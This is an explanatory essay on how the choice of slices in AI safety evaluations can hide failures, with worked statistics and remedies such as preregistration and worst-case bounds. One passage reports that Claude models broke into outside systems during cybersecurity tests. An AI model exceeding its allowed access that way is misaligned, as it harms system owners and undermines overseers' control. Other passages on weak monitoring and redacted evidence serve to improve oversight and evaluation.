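Leaving out a slice with a high failure rate lowers the overall failure rate as well as removing a row from the table. For example, in a test with 500 prompts in each of 12 languages, a model might fail on 70 prompts in Amharic and 5 in each of the other languages. The overall failure rate is 125 out of 6,000, or 2.1%. Without Amharic, it is 1%, both overall and in every remaining language.

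If the developer drops the Amharic row but keeps the original totals, a reader can recover it by subtraction. The totals are 125 failures in 6,000 prompts, and the eleven published rows account for 55 failures in 5,500, so the missing row must have 70 failures in 500. If the developer also removes Amharic from the totals, nothing in the report shows that the row existed. If nobody wrote any Amharic prompts, even the developer doesn't know about the problem. Dropping refusals or unreadable answers, as described earlier, can also leave failures out.

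### Fairness gerrymandering

Failures can also stay hidden when the report includes every prompt and every slice is large. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes a classifier that gives a positive decision only to black men and white women, and to all of them. If the four combinations of race and gender are equally common, half of each race and half of each gender receive a positive decision. The classifier therefore looks fair when people are grouped by race alone or by gender alone, even though it rejects every black woman and every white man.

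A language model could have the same pattern if it becomes unreliable when the user writes in a different language from the company that deployed it. Suppose the company's instructions are in English or Thai, the user's prompt is in English or Thai, and the model fails on 20% of prompts when the languages differ and on none when they match:

| | English instructions | Thai instructions | All instructions |
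|---|---|---|---|
| English prompt | 0 of 250 (0%) | 50 of 250 (20%) | 50 of 500 (10%) |
| Thai prompt | 50 of 250 (20%) | 0 of 250 (0%) | 50 of 500 (10%) |
| All prompts | 50 of 500 (10%) | 50 of 500 (10%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

Every slice defined by a single property has a failure rate of 10% and a lift of zero. An evaluator who saw only those slices would conclude that language made no difference, although all the failures come from a mismatch between languages. A larger test would estimate the same four rates more precisely but would still not reveal the mismatch.

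Checking pairs of properties finds the failures in this example, but it can miss failures that depend on three or more properties. For example, a model might fail only on prompts where an odd number of three yes-or-no properties are "yes". If it fails on 20% of those prompts and the eight combinations are equally common, every slice defined by one or two of the properties again has a failure rate of 10%.

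Of the search methods described earlier, Slice Finder would find the mismatch, because it tries pairs of properties when no single property passes its tests. TIDE could miss it, because it chooses divisions by how much they reduce the variance of the scores. Dividing by prompt language or by instruction language doesn't reduce the variance at all, whereas dividing by whether the languages match reduces it from 0.09 to 0.08. TIDE would therefore find the mismatch only if its language model proposed the match as a property, or if it first made a division that doesn't reduce the variance.

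Kearns and colleagues also found similar violations when they applied standard machine learning methods to real datasets. A later survey, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), describes follow-up work from 2019 in which common methods for making classifiers fair often met the fairness requirement on single attributes but substantially violated it on combinations of them. This evidence concerns classifiers, so it doesn't show how often a language model's safety failures follow this pattern.

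### Auditing every combination

Kearns and colleagues propose to require fairness on a whole family of slices, such as every combination of the recorded attributes. For each slice g in the family, the rule is

α(g) · β(g) ≤ γ

where α(g) is the slice's share of the data, β(g) is the absolute difference between its rate and the overall rate, and γ is the largest violation the auditor will accept. The rate can be the share of positive decisions or the share of false positives. In a test made up of requests the model should refuse, a false positive is an unsafe answer, so the rate is the failure rate. For Thai prompts with English instructions, α is 0.25 and β is 0.10, so the product is 0.025. For every single-property slice in the table, it is zero.

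The auditor can look for a violation by treating it as a prediction problem:

1. Choose the attributes and the family of slices.
2. Label each prompt by whether the model failed on it.
3. Find the slice that best predicts these labels, counting every prompt inside it as a predicted failure and every prompt outside it as a predicted success.
4. If the slice predicts better than guesswork, calculate α · β for it and for the prompts outside it, and report any product above the limit.

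When failures are rare, the auditor has to give them extra weight, or the most accurate prediction will be that the model never fails. The table has nine safe responses for each failure, so each failure counts nine times. "Thai prompt" then predicts the labels with 50% weighted accuracy, which is no better than guessing. "Thai prompt with English instructions" reaches 64%, so the auditor can find it without a theory of why the model fails.

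Kearns and colleagues prove that auditing is exactly as hard as this kind of prediction, which computer scientists call weak agnostic learning. Under standard assumptions, no algorithm can solve either problem in a reasonable time on every dataset, even when the slices are simple combinations of yes-or-no attributes. The obstacle is computing time more than data. With 20 attributes there are about 3.5 billion slices, but the number of examples needed to estimate all their rates grows only roughly in proportion to the number of attributes. A test set can therefore contain enough information to reveal a bad slice that no known method is sure to find in a reasonable time.

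The worst case may be rare in practice. If an ordinary learning method solves the prediction problem on a particular dataset, it also solves the auditing problem there. Kearns and colleagues used linear regression this way on crime data with 18 protected attributes, and trained classifiers whose false positive rates were approximately equal across a large family of groups. An evaluator can confirm a bad slice found by such a shortcut by counting the failures in it, but finding no bad slice is much weaker evidence, because the shortcut may have missed one.

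### Treating too few examples as no problem

A model fails on 2% of prompts overall and on 2 of the 25 prompts (8%) about caring for a newborn. The evaluators report "no significant difference" for the newborn prompts. But the 95% confidence interval for that slice runs from about 1% to 26%, so the model's true failure rate there could plausibly be lower than its overall rate or thirteen times as high.

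*A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021), a study of medical predictions, reports that its estimates for small groups of patients are imprecise and that it may have lacked the power to detect differences between groups. A safety report could likewise print "not enough data" in a small slice's row, with the counts and interval, instead of leaving the row blank or marking it as passed.

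A minimum slice size can also hide a problem that the data are sufficient to show. If a model fails on 30 of 200 prompts about medication, a report that treats them as one slice will clearly show the 15% failure rate. But if the report divides the prompts among ten drugs, with 20 prompts each, and requires at least 50 prompts per slice, it will omit all ten slices and hide the failures, just as merging slices too broadly does.

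The rule from Kearns and colleagues can also hide failures in a small slice, because it multiplies the difference between the slice's failure rate and the overall rate by the slice's share of the data. If the overall failure rate is 1%, a slice with 1% of the data and a 50% failure rate scores only 0.0049. An auditor who set γ, the highest score allowed, at 0.005 would accept that model. Kearns and colleagues note that some allowance for small groups is necessary, since nobody can estimate their rates precisely. An evaluator who cares about a rare hazard should therefore collect more prompts about it before the audit.

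Evaluators can also generate extra examples. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (2023) reports experiments in which real test data sometimes badly overstated or understated performance on a subgroup by chance, and estimates from synthetic data had a smaller worst-case error. Evaluators should report results on generated prompts separately from those on user prompts.

### Accident and incentive

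A search can leave out a slice by accident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude models had broken into outside systems. Anthropic used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and disclosed three incidents in July. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Anthropic noticed that the search had missed a set of transcripts from tests in which Claude also had internet access. It found a fourth incident among the missed transcripts.

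Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for review by Claude, which identified the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. The original search missed the fourth incident because of an error in deciding which transcripts belonged to the slice "had internet access", so reading the 141,000 transcripts more carefully would not have revealed it.

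Developers also have an incentive to prefer favourable results. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan reports Anthropic's advice that decisions about whether to launch a model and which safeguards it needs can depend on the quality of the tests. Small design choices, such as whether the questions are multiple-choice and how the answer options are arranged, can change a result. Someone who makes several such choices after seeing the results can usually find a defensible version of the test that makes the model look better.

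Reporting only the best of several test results can make a model look safer by chance alone. If a model's true failure rate is 2% and a developer runs five separate tests of 500 prompts each, the lowest of the five observed rates will average about 1.3%. Publishing only that test would understate the failure rate by about a third, even if every response was scored correctly.

An incentive can influence the results even when nobody intends to deceive. An evaluator may check a slice for faulty prompts because its failure rate is alarming, find a few and exclude the slice, but never check the slices with reassuring rates. A written rule for excluding and merging slices, applied regardless of their failure rates, removes some of this bias. Unless the report includes the rule and the date it was written, readers of the final table usually can't tell whether the choice of slices hid failures by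 accident or because of an incentive.

### Evidence withheld from public reports

Outside reviewers sometimes see both the full evidence and the published version. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument that Anthropic's models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment as of July 2026. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

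The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) does discuss internal monitoring, in an appendix that includes a section on important limitations. But it omits examples, which changes how well the monitoring appears to work, much as a missing row can change an average. Readers of the public version can't judge how serious or typical those examples were.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe the October review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal report, so Anthropic had already selected the evidence they saw. Anthropic could also have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments.

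Anthropic does not appear to have replied publicly to that review, but co-founder Sam McCandlish did respond to a November METR report on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. According to that report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

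That is a legitimate reason to withhold some details, but a summary can also lose important information. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public and private accounts of the speed-up. In the public report from August, Anthropic said that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

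The difference between "less than two" and "roughly two" could affect a judgment about thresholds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

These cases are good evidence that a public summary can give a more favourable impression than the full record, even when each published statement is defensible. However, they involve evidence withheld from risk reports, not slices missing from a table of failure rates, and none of them shows that anyone intended to mislead.

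### Fixing the slices in advance

Clinical researchers often register the groups they will compare before a trial begins, and safety evaluators could do the same. A useful registration would define each slice precisely enough for someone else to assign prompts to it. It would also include the scoring rule, the minimum slice size, the conditions for merging slices and the planned number of prompts per slice. For example, it might specify that evaluators will merge any topic with fewer than 100 prompts into its parent category but still report that topic's counts separately.

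Instead of publishing the document before the test, the developer can give a dated copy to an outside party or publish only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the text. Changing even one word would change the code, so readers can later check that the developer has released the original document.

Registration prevents someone from choosing a division because of its results. Bi and colleagues warn that some bias can remain, even with separate test data, if an analyst tried several numbers of clusters, merged some clusters and selected one comparison from many before running the final test. A registration would have to specify those steps as well as the final list of slices.

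A developer can register its slices and still hide a failure in at least two ways. It can run a private test first and register only the slices where the model did well. It can also register uninformative properties, such as the two separate language columns in the earlier example, and accurately report 10% for every slice. An outside party should check when the developer first ran the prompts and whether the registered list covers plausible combinations of properties.

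Evaluators should keep looking for new problems after the list of slices is registered. A report can put the registered slices in one table and those discovered later, with their holdout results, in another. The developer could then register any important new slices for the next model.

### Letting an outside party choose some slices

Suppose there are 40 plausible slices and the model does badly on three of them. A developer who controls the list can leave out all three. If an outside party chooses ten of the 40 at random, the chance of including at least one bad slice is

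1 − (30 · 29 · 28) / (40 · 39 · 38) ≈ 59%

With 20 slices chosen at random, the chance rises to 88%. Someone who knows the users or the hazard should do better than random choice. Keeping the choice secret until the developer has finished training the model helps, since the developer could otherwise improve the model on those slices alone.

Outside scrutiny can also expose accidents. In the cybersecurity case, Anthropic noticed the omission only because it had to assemble transcripts for METR.

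An outside party can choose only slices for which it has data or can write prompts. If the developer supplies the list of 40 slices, the Amharic prompts may not be on it. The outside party should therefore be able to request the original logs, add its own prompts and see a count of everything excluded.

External evaluators also need the right to say what they found. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a review in which METR and the research group Redwood Research gave OpenAI a 61-page internal report but agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so. Under such terms, readers can't tell whether the summary leaves out something important. The evaluators said they expected more transparency in future.

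### Publishing every slice with its size

A full table makes it harder to hide a failure by merging or omitting slices. It should give the number of prompts and failures in each slice, including slices with no failures and those too small for a precise rate. If the slices overlap, the report should also give the counts for their combinations. In the two-language example, the four single-property rates would be the same whether failures were concentrated in two combinations or spread evenly over all four, so readers need the counts for each combination to tell these cases apart.

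A table of 59,048 slices is too long to read, so a developer could print only the registered slices and provide a data file with one row per prompt, listing the prompt's attributes and result but not its text. Readers could then build any slice they wanted, but only from recorded attributes, and they would need to correct for chance findings, as discussed earlier.

Some results should not be public. Naming a weak slice may show attackers which requests to try, and very small groups of user data may identify people. An outside reviewer can then examine the full table and tell readers whether the missing rows matter. METR took this approach in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), where it read an unredacted version and discussed the public version's redactions in its findings.

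METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where it notes otherwise, no additional redacted information was important to METR's conclusions. Other reports could use this statement as a model. It is more useful than just a count of redactions, because removing one row can matter more than removing fifty, but readers must still trust METR's judgment and its access to the evidence.

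### A bound that names no slice

A developer can also report how badly the model does on the worst part of the data, without listing or naming any slices. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, define this figure as the highest average loss over any subpopulation that makes up at least a chosen share α of the data. If the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, this is the highest average failure rate:

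W_α = max over Q of the average of μ(Z) in Q, where Q has a share of at least α

Z stands for the chosen attributes, such as topic and language, and μ(Z) is the failure rate among prompts with those attributes. Q can include part of a group as well as whole groups. To find the worst case, the evaluator sorts the prompts by μ(Z) from highest to lowest, takes them from the top until their total share reaches α, and averages μ(Z) over them.

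Four topics make up 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a test:

| Topic | Share of prompts | Failure rate | Contribution to the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 40% | 0.5% | 0.2 points |
| Travel | 30% | 1% | 0.3 points |
| Law | 20% | 2% | 0.4 points |
| Medicine | 10% | 8% | 0.8 points |

The average failure rate is 1.7%. The worst 20% of the data consists of all the medical prompts and half of the legal ones, so

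W₀.₂ = (0.10 × 8% + 0.10 × 2%) / 0.20 = 5%

Any subpopulation built from these topics that contains at least 20% of the prompts must have a failure rate of 5% or less. The developer can publish this figure without revealing that medicine is the weak topic, which reduces the risk of guiding attackers. Only an outside reviewer who recalculated the figure would need to know the topics.

Li and colleagues also give an equivalent formula, known in finance as conditional value-at-risk:

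W_α = min over η of { η + (1/α) · E[max(μ(Z) − η, 0)] }

Here η is a threshold failure rate and E is the average over all prompts. In the example, the best threshold is 2%. Only medicine exceeds it, by 6 points, so the formula gives 2% + (0.10 × 6%) / 0.20, which is again 5%. With this version, a computer can search over a single number instead of every possible subpopulation.

The evaluator has to choose α, and Li and colleagues suggest basing it on the smallest group that needs protection. In data on warfarin, a blood thinner, the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over made up 5% of the sample, so α = 5% would cover all groups of at least that size. Alternatively, the evaluator can fix the highest acceptable failure rate and report the smallest α for which the bound does not exceed that rate. In the four-topic example, a limit of 4% gives α = 30%, and a limit of 3% gives α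 = 45%. A smaller α is better because the guarantee then covers smaller groups.

Choosing a large α can hide a small slice. A reader who knows only that the worst 20% of the data has a 5% failure rate can't rule out a slice with 2% of the data and a 50% failure rate, because the average would still be 5% if all the other prompts in the worst 20% were safe. Reporting the bound for several shares helps. In the example, the failure rate is 8% for the worst 10%, 5% for the worst 20% and 2.8% for the worst 50%.

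When prompts have many attributes, the evaluator can see whether each prompt failed but not μ(Z), the true failure rate for prompts with the same attributes. Li and colleagues split the data in two. They use one part to train a model that predicts the loss from the attributes, and the other to estimate the worst-case average from those predictions, correcting for the model's errors. If the prediction model ranks the prompts badly, the subset it selects will usually fail less often than the true worst subset, and the evaluator could report a reassuring figure as a result.

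The choice of attributes matters even with perfect estimates. In the warfarin data, examining age and race together revealed significant differences in prediction error between groups that examining each separately did not. The same can happen with the four topics. Suppose half the prompts in every topic are framed as fiction and all the failures are in that half. Suppose also that each month has the same mix of prompts and the same failure rate. The bound for the worst 20% of the data would be:

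| Attributes used | Failure rate in the worst 20% |
|---|---|
| Month | 1.7% |
| Topic | 5.0% |
| Topic and framing | 6.5% |
| Attributes that single out every failure | 8.5% |

The model's responses are the same in every row. With perfect estimates, adding an attribute can only raise the bound or leave it unchanged, so a developer who wants a low figure could use only the month. At the other extreme, if the attributes single out every failure, the bound depends only on the overall failure rate and α.

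The bound doesn't prevent gerrymandering either, unless the attributes include the relevant combination. In the two-language example, the worst quarter of the data fails at 10% if the only attribute is the prompt's language, and at 20% if the instruction's language is also included. An evaluator who uses the bound should register the attributes and the share α before the test, as with named slices.
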